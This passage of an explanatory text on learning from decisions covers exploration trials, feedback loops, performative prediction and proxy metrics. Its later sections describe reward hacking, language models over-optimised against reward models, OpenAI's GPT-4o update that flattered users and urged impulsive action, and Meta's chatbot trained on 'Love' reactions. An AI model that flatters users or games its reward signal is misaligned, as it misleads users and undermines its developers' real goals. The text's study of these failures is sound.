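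The test is worth running even if the lender is fairly confident in its estimate. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to a true rate of 95%, with 85% as the only alternative. If the rate is 95%, the trial itself earns 10,000, and the first full year of approvals earns another 50,000. Counting only that year, the trial breaks even when

$$10{,}000(1-q) = 60{,}000q,$$

so $q$ is about 14%. If the lender expects five such years, a probability of about 4% is enough.

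This assumes that 200 loans are enough to tell the two repayment rates apart, and they nearly always are. The lender should expect about 30 defaults if the true rate is 85% and about 10 if it is 95%. If it approves the group when fewer than 20 default, it will choose wrongly less than 2% of the time in either case. The trial could not reliably distinguish 89% from 91%, but at those rates the lender gains or loses only 10 per loan on average, so a wrong choice matters much less.

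The lender must choose the 200 applicants at random from the 1,000. If loan officers picked the most promising ones, the lender would learn little about the others and would have selective labels again. Fixing the number of loans also limits the loss if the group repays much less often than expected. If the true repayment rate were 70%, the trial would lose 40,000 on average, and it could not lose more than 180,000 at any repayment rate.

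### Hiring with an uncertainty bonus

Li, Raymond and Bergman tested a similar idea on 88,666 job applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés. About 90% of the interviews that followed did not lead to a hire, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

The researchers trained a model on applicants interviewed before 2018 to predict who would be hired, then compared two ways of using it to select later applicants. One chose the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, as LinUCB does, so it favoured people whose backgrounds were unusual in the training data. Both selected as many people as the recruiters had and updated after every 100 applicants.

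| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 32% |
| Prediction plus uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The bonus reduced the hiring rate by five percentage points compared with prediction alone, which may be a short-term loss from exploration. The test data cover 16 months, which is too short to show whether the extra learning would eventually make up for it.

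The estimates for the two models depend on the corrections described above, because the company had never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. The researchers reweighted the applicants it had interviewed, assuming that recruiters knew little beyond the recorded résumé data. This assumption is more plausible here than in most settings, since recruiters did not meet applicants before deciding whom to interview. As a check, the researchers used the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient recruiters, and found no sign that strict recruiters were choosing better people.

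The models could also learn only from applicants the company had interviewed. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre majors and the company had interviewed only five of them, the model could learn from just those five. The measure of success was the company's own hiring decision, so any bias in its interviews would carry over to the models. A live trial would remove the limit on learning, but any interview bias would still carry over.

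### Tax audits that also measure the population

A tax authority learns whether a return is accurate only by auditing it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs targeted audits to recover money and a separate program of about 15,000 random audits a year to estimate how much tax people underreport. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could do both.

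The researchers used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population, since the true result of each was known. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and learned the results a year later. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted adjustments recovered $43.6 million, but the resulting estimate of average underreporting was off by 16.4% on average. Choosing at random recovered only $12.7 million.

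The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns by predicted adjustment and draws more often from groups with higher predictions. Each return's chance of selection is known, so the method can reweight the results to represent all returns. It recovered $41.5 million, which was not clearly different from the greedy method's total, and reduced the average error to 0.4%.

That figure is an average over repeated simulations, and the individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31% against about 9% for the greedy method. An agency that must publish an unbiased figure may accept that much variation, but one that wants to be close in a given year might not. A simpler method chose some returns at random and estimated the rest with a model. It recovered 41.3 million, with an average error of 6.1% and a standard deviation of 7.5%.

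An uncertainty bonus did less well here than the hiring study might suggest. It led to more audits of people with high incomes but recovered no more money than the greedy method. The researchers suspect that underreporting at high incomes is harder to predict, so the bonus favored cases whose uncertainty more audits would not reduce. The greedy method may also have benefited from year-to-year variation in tax returns, which gave it some exploration without a bonus. The lender can't count on such variation if it refuses the same group every year.

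### Is it acceptable to experiment on people?

One objection to exploration is that it uses people to benefit the system. A borrower who defaults on a trial loan may have debts and a damaged credit record afterward, and a taxpayer who did nothing wrong still has to go through an audit. In the IRS simulation, 53% of the purely random audits found an adjustment of less than $200, compared with 38% under Adaptive Bin Sampling.

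Refusing to explore also harms people, and these harms are easier to miss because nobody records them. If the group's repayment rate is really 95%, then 950 of the 1,000 people the lender refuses each year would have repaid, and the trial would lead to about 10 defaults. Even if the lender is right that the rate is 85%, 850 of them would have repaid, although lending to the whole group would not have been profitable. The trial would then lead to about 30 defaults.

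This reply works best when exploration gives people something they asked for, such as a loan or an interview. A lender could also tell applicants that the loan is part of a trial and offer gentler terms if they fall behind. The reply is weaker for audits, which nobody asks for, and for parole, where the prisoner benefits from release but someone else may become the victim of a crime.

Ensign and colleagues accept that releasing prisoners at random may be unworkable. They suggest that randomly assigning judges can partly replace it, because a prisoner's chance of release then depends on which judge hears the case. But this gives enough randomness only if the judges' average probability of release is close to one half. Most judges may be reluctant to release convicted murderers, for example, so the system would still learn very little about these prisoners.

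## How do a model's decisions change the data it learns from next?

A feedback loop exists when a model's decisions affect the data it later learns from. The lender already has one, because it sees repayment only for the applicants it approves. Its decisions can also change what borrowers do. A high interest rate can push a borrower into default, and repeated refusals can discourage people from applying at all. The next model then learns from these results as if they were facts about borrowers rather than partly effects of the lender's decisions.

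### Five places where a loop can form

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort feedback loops into five types, according to which part of the process a decision alters. They checked these types against 27 papers on the subject and note that all five can occur in lending at once.

| Loop | What the decision alters | How it could happen at the lender |
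|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People from a group with many refusals stop applying. |
| Individual | The person | A refused applicant has to close a business and becomes less able to repay. |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | A borrower repays a loan, and their credit score rises. |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate causes a default. |
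| Model | Which results reach the training data | A refused applicant leaves no repayment record. |

The feedback loop in which a model's decisions determine which outcomes it can learn from is called the selective labels problem. Some feedback loops are also adversarial, because people deliberately change their features or behavior to get a better decision.

A remedy for one loop may do nothing for another, so it helps to know which is at work. Trial loans to refused applicants would give the lender the missing repayment records, but they wouldn't bring back people who had stopped applying. Sampling loops are also hard to notice. Pagan and colleagues give the example of non-native speakers who give up on a voice assistant because it works badly for them. The company then collects even less of their speech, and its records contain mostly satisfied customers.

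Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system in which users left if it didn't recommend a particular item to them. Each new user came from one of two groups, with a probability equal to that group's current share of users. The group less interested in the item shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. The simulation had only one item, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real platforms. Feedback loops can also reduce a bias, and Pagan and colleagues suggest asking whether a process settles down, and where, instead of calling a loop positive or negative.

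### Patrols that find crime where they go

Predictive policing software uses recorded crimes to decide where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they discover there, and the software learns from the new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls. The aim is for each area's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime.

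Each red ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball for one in area B. Every day, the police department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. If not, the urn stays as it was.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The patrols ought to split evenly, but one area's share of them is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%. A few lucky early finds in one area bring more patrols there, which lead to more finds, and nothing in the process corrects the imbalance.

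The result is worse when the rates differ. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should then get about 52% of the patrols. But with that share, B accounts for about 55% of the crimes found, because it has both more crime and more patrols. This raises its share of patrols, which again raises its share of the crimes found. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%.

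The drift can be very slow. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, a rough calculation suggests that A's record would have to grow to more than three billion times its starting size before B received 90% of the patrols. The drift is much faster when the gap in crime rates is larger or when the system discards old records, as real systems often do.

The researchers also ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, but estimated drug use differed by a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1. Based on drug use, the first district should have received 61% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with nearly all of them.

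Crimes that residents report are less of a problem, because residents can report them whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues compared Oakland's two districts with the most recorded incidents, giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, and by their formula the urn settles at about 60%. The error is fairly small, but the calculation assumes that residents of every district report crime at its true rate, and they acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption.

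The correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often patrols visit. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the department discards 90% of the finds from A and 10% of those from B. The expected number of new balls per day is then $0.9 \times 0.1 \times \lambda_A$ for A and $0.1 \times 0.9 \times \lambda_B$ for B, where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates. Both rates are multiplied by 0.09, so the ratio of new balls depends only on the crime rates. Dividing each find by the probability of a patrol in that area, as in inverse propensity weighting, would have the same effect.

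A police department can apply this correction to the data before the software receives it, without changing the software. In year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, the uncorrected patrol shares varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct level. With the correction, they fluctuated around that level but were still noisy, partly because the correction discards data. When patrols split 90 to 10 between two areas with equal crime rates, it keeps only 18% of what they find. The correction also can't help with an area that patrols never visit.

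### When the prediction changes the outcome

In the urn model, patrols don't affect crime, so the true crime rates stay fixed and only the records become inaccurate. A loan decision, however, can change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that change the distribution of what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default.

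Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of cases, including their outcomes, that would result from using that model. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $Z$, its performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed and looks for the $\theta$ with the smallest loss. Here $\theta$ also determines the data, and the operator usually doesn't know how.

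The common response is to keep retraining. The operator collects data under the current model $\theta_t$, fits the best model to those data, and puts it to use:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Suppose that, for one group of borrowers, the lender's interest rates have this effect:

$$\text{actual default rate} = 5 + 0.5 \times \text{predicted default rate},$$

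with both rates in percent. The lender starts by predicting 5%, and 7.5% default. It retrains, predicts 7.5%, and raises the interest rate, and now 8.75% default. The predictions approach 10%, and each retraining halves the remaining gap. Since the lender waits a year for each set of outcomes, it would take more than four years to reach 9.7%.

When the predicted default risk reaches 10%, the prediction is correct, because $5 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10$, and further retraining doesn't change it. But only 5% of these borrowers would default if the lender charged them the rate for a predicted risk of zero, so the higher interest that the lender charges because of the prediction causes half of the defaults.

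With a coefficient of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the predictions start at 5%, 11%, 18.2% and 26.8%, and each increase is 20% larger than the one before. The formula would give a prediction above 100% at the eighth retraining, so it must stop holding before then, but the lender would already have done a lot of damage. With a coefficient of exactly 1, the predictions rise by five points at each retraining and also never settle.

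Retraining can also make predictions overshoot in alternating directions. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app. If the app predicts that a road will be fast, drivers crowd onto it and make it slow, so the app's predictions could alternate in a similar way.

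### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. The earth mover's distance measures this movement, roughly as how much probability has to shift and how far. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least upward curvature of the loss around its minimum. The smoothness $\beta$ is the greatest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

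To see why the condition works, suppose two models are a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Since the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, this moves its minimum by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. After retraining, the two models are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as before. If this factor is below 1, every round brings them closer.

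For the lender, with squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so their ratio is 1. The sensitivity is the coefficient in the formula. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence for a coefficient of 0.5 but not for 1.2, which agrees with the arithmetic.

The guarantee needs each of these conditions. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can jump between two extremes even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that, under this assumption, the world reacts to each model as if it were the first one used. This is doubtful for the lender, because borrowers who defaulted under last year's model still have damaged credit this year.

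### Why a stable model may not be the best one

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models, and it may differ from the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X,$$

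where $\mu$ is the effect of the feature and $\varepsilon$ the effect of the prediction. With squared error, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable value is 0.25. When $X$ is $+1$, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time, which is exactly right, and its average loss is 0.1875. The optimal value is one third. That model predicts 83% when the true figure is 77%, but its average loss is lower, at about 0.183, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

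In the lender's case, by contrast, the optimal model reduces error by preventing defaults. At the stable prediction of 10%, the average squared error is 0.09. If the lender predicted zero and priced its loans accordingly, 5% of borrowers would default and the average squared error would be only 0.05, although the prediction would be wrong. Both optimal models reduce the prediction loss by making people's outcomes easier to predict, which isn't guaranteed to be good for those people or even for the lender's profits.

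Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for a strongly convex loss whose value doesn't change too abruptly with the data, stable and optimal models lie close together when $\varepsilon$ is small. A lender whose prices barely affect defaults can therefore settle for a stable model. When the effect is strong, the optimal model may be worth looking for, but it is much harder to find. An operator can check that a model is stable using only the data from that model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to confirm it is optimal, the operator would need to know how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce.

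### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that AUC can rise because a model is harming people.

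A hypothetical cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped giving it to the patients who benefited most.

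As a hypothetical example, suppose the two groups are equal in size. Suppose also that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with treatment and 25% without it. Under the new policy, 15 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. The AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to about 0.68, because the patients predicted to die are now more likely to die.

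A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If a hospital starts giving extra care to high-risk patients and the care works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, which lowers the AUC. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts models that predict readmission, which can lead to follow-up care that prevents it, with models that predict death, which can lead doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who then dies.

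Calibration does not rule out harm either. A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it either changed no treatment or changed only treatments that had no effect. Their proof covers a simple setting, with one two-valued feature and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. Retraining can also restore calibration without undoing the harm, as in the lender's example, where the model is perfectly calibrated at the stable rate of 10%.

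### Retraining after an alert has worked

A model can also lose accuracy because doctors act on its warnings. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this "label inversion". A model warns that a patient may die, the doctors act, and the patient survives. The hospital's records show dangerous symptoms followed by survival, and the next model trained on them learns that those symptoms are less dangerous than they are.

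The researchers simulated this with records from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. For one model, which predicted death after admission to intensive care, they divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one, simulated its use in the next, and then retrained it. They set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. When only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, one retraining raised the share of survivors with false alarms from 56% to 73% (specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27).

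That was one of the larger declines. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Successful alerts may not explain the whole drop, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly judged safe would die from getting less attention. These patients looked healthy in the records, so their deaths could have considerably distorted what the model learned. The simulation shows that a small amount of successful use can make a retrained model worse, but it doesn't estimate what happens in any actual hospital.

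Vaid and colleagues tried recording which patients had received care because of an alert, and removing those patients from the training data. Both fixes helped, but neither fully restored specificity. Using one model can also make models developed later perform worse. When a hospital first used a model to prevent kidney injury, a later model for predicting death performed worse, because some deaths that would have followed kidney injuries no longer occurred.

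The retrained model's lower risk estimate is accurate for patients whose doctors receive alerts. It becomes dangerous when doctors use it to decide who needs no alert.

### The conflict between changing people and learning about them

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on people who react to it will work for others in *Performative Learning Theory*. Suppose an employment office trains a model on $n$ job seekers, and at most $m$ of them change in response to its predictions in any round. The researchers prove an upper limit on the model's excess error in the wider population. One part of this limit shrinks as the sample grows, but another grows with $m/n$, the largest share of people who react in a round. More data removes that second part only if the share goes to zero.

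An office that uses its predictions to help more people therefore has a weaker guarantee of how well the model will perform on the next people it assesses. Repeated retraining can weaken the guarantee further, because each round adds new reactions to the earlier ones. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. For example, a routing app might test well in San Francisco because drivers there follow its predictions, but fail in the rest of the Bay Area.

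Records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate the limit. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, about 3%. The records did not include any actual predictions, but treating these changes as reactions to a model gives a limit of about 0.30 on the gap between training error and population error, of which 0.29 comes from the reactions. This limit is very cautious, since a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has an error of only 0.69 on the same scale, and the true gap may be far smaller.

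Rodemann and colleagues' advice on using people's reactions is more useful in practice. Retraining on people who have already reacted weakens the guarantee, but counting how many react in each round improves the estimate of how the wider population will respond. They get the strongest guarantee by keeping the original model and using the later rounds only to estimate this response.

### How to detect a loop, and what it costs

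Since accuracy can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, an operator needs to find out what would have happened under different decisions. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's release is a weak test. Defaults may rise because of a recession, for example, and a hospital may change its treatments in the same month it introduces a model.

A better method is to change the predictions slightly at random and measure how much the outcomes change. Before setting interest rates, the lender could add two percentage points to the predicted default rate for a random half of its borrowers and subtract two for the others. A prediction of 10% would become 12% or 8%, for which the formula above implies default rates of 11% and 9%. Dividing the two-point difference in default rates by the four-point difference in predictions recovers the coefficient of 0.5.

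To have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference as in the earlier A/B test, the lender needs about 3,500 loans in each half and another year to see the outcomes. The estimated coefficient would then have a margin of error of about 0.35, just small enough to show that the coefficient is below 1 and that retraining should settle. Halving the perturbation would be gentler on borrowers but require about four times as many loans. Even in the larger experiment, the total number of defaults should stay about the same because the two halves balance out, but about 35 people would default because a random draw raised their interest rate.

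The other main method is a holdout, a randomly chosen group whose treatment doesn't depend on the model. The lender could charge a random 5% of its borrowers a fixed rate. If 7.5% of them default and 10% of the others do, the lender needs about 930 holdout loans to have the same chance of detecting the loop, which would take 19 weeks at 50 a week. A recession would raise defaults in both groups, so the lender could tell a shift it caused from one it didn't. The holdout also supplies training data that the model's prices haven't affected.

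For a hospital, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Randomising individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start to treat the rest differently. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the trial needs about twice as many patients as one that randomises them individually.

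How much harm a holdout does depends on how good the model is, which the operator doesn't know beforehand. If alerts save one life in every 200 patients, withholding them from 2,000 patients leads to ten more deaths on average. If the alerts do harm, the patients in the holdout avoid it.

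## What happens when the feedback measures something other than the goal?

The lender wants borrowers to repay, but it has to wait a year to find out whether they do. To update its model sooner, it could reward the model for a result available after three months, such as whether borrowers made their first three payments on time. On-time payment during those months would be a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

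Suppose that in past loans 95% of borrowers made the first three payments on time, and 96% of those borrowers repaid in full, compared with 40% of the others. Overall, about 93% repaid, for an average profit of 32 per loan. The lender now lets the model set payment schedules too, and the model learns that small early payments followed by larger ones raise the share of borrowers who pass the three-month check to 99%. If those who pass still repaid as often as before, the average profit would rise to 54 per loan. But the larger payments are harder to meet, and only 88% of those who pass now repay in full. The lender's figures look better than before for most of a year, but it loses about 25 per loan on average.

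This is reward hacking, or raising the measured reward in a way that doesn't serve the goal behind it. A model can do this without intending to cheat, as long as it has a reward and a way to raise it.

### Why a good proxy can fail under pressure

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the lender's case, the new schedules weakened the connection between early payment and full repayment. A proxy can also fail without any such change, because a system searches hard for high scores.

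Let the proxy be $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. Suppose an operator has 10,000 candidate policies, whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for 9,900 of them. The other 100 are no better or worse on average, but they exploit a loophole that adds 5 to their scores. The correlation between the proxy and the goal across all the policies is about 0.9.

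| Policies the operator keeps | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50% by proxy | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Best 5% by proxy | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Best 1% by proxy | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Moderate selection helps because most of the high scores reflect real quality. Under strict selection, nearly all the remaining policies use the loophole, and most of the benefit disappears. The high correlation didn't indicate this because it mainly describes ordinary policies, which strict selection removes.

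The severity of the problem depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of the law when the errors are normally distributed. If the goal is normally distributed too, choosing higher scores keeps improving it, though by less than the scores rise. But when extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores, so that further optimisation does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a case in which the correlation disappears among the top scores while the goal keeps rising. A lost correlation is therefore a reason to check for harm, but doesn't prove that there is any.

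The check requires some measure of the goal itself. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures how far the true reward at full optimisation falls below the highest true reward at any level of optimisation. In the table, the true value peaks at 1.7 and then drops to 0.3, while the proxy score rises throughout.

Language models can show the same pattern. Developers often train them against a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that as training pushes up the reward model's score, true performance first rises and then falls. They measured "true" performance with another, fixed reward model instead of human judgement, so the experiment is good evidence that the pattern can occur but weaker evidence of how large the drop would be in a real product.

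### Health costs in place of health needs

A proxy can also be wrong before anyone optimises it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The extra care was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' medical costs. The study compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

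The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

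The gap arose because Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including barriers to care and lower trust in the health system. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Their share rose to 46.5% in a simulation that removed the difference in health between Black and White patients with the same score.

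More data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the model already predicted costs accurately. The researchers trained new models to predict different outcomes. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. The group selected by the second model accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1%, down from 16.5%) but a larger share of chronic conditions (14.8%, up from 10.5%).

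The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted health and predicted cost and reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too, since doctors can miss some conditions, but measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker.

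### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

Cost was a worse proxy for one group of patients than for another, but engagement can mislead even about a single person, who may click on things they would rather not see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter, whose algorithm ranked tweets by predicted actions such as replying or lingering.

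In February 2023, they recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown at the top of the user's page and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile towards the user's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users wanted the algorithm's selections slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political selections less, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what users wanted mainly for political tweets.

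Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. An A/B test that measured only time spent would have favoured the algorithm and missed what users said about the political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about 20 tweets for each user by what that user said they wanted. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect proxy if the goal includes a less hostile public debate. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side.

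The study covers a single period, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The re-ranking had only about 20 tweets to choose from, so its result is weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Asking a chatbot's users directly whether they liked an answer doesn't remove the problem. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy.

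OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no figures that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

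OpenAI had run four kinds of checks before the release. Its offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off but didn't specifically report sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

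OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were enough to hold back an update that had done well on every measure. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had only learned to please people would have scored well on them even if its answers were no better.

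The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days was enough for the release to reach a great many of them.

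OpenAI later tightened its release rules. The lender could withdraw a bad update just as quickly, but it would still be bound by the loans it had already made.

### Meta's training on "Love" reactions

Meta has published more detailed figures on the effects of optimising a chatbot for users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would receive a heart, or "Love" reaction. Users give this reaction to about one in every 1,000 messages from Meta's chatbot.

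The reward model was very good at comparing existing chatbots. The researchers used it to score ten versions on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured when it tested those versions on live users. They recommend using the score to help decide which updates to release, alongside checks of safety, accuracy and helpfulness.

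However, none of those ten versions had been directly optimised for Love reactions. As with the 10,000 policies above, a high correlation among ordinary candidates doesn't show what will happen once a system is optimised for the score. The researchers tested this by training three versions that differed only in the weight they gave the predicted Love reaction.

| Measure | No weight on Love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
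|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With the higher weight, Love reactions rose by 28%, from 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The lower weight produced about a third of the gain in Love reactions and a little over a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, but safety violations rose about as much as with the higher weight.

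The increase in "bye" came from the training data. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both versions trained for Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The reward model had still correctly predicted that Love reactions would rise. The problem was that Love reactions don't reliably indicate good conversations, and the correlation of 0.95 doesn't measure how well they do. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But people who already enjoy a chatbot may both give more Love reactions and come back more often, so this pattern doesn't show that earning more Love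 reactions makes the chatbot better for them.

The smaller gain is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and should probably be wider because it treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one person's reactions are likely to resemble each other.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

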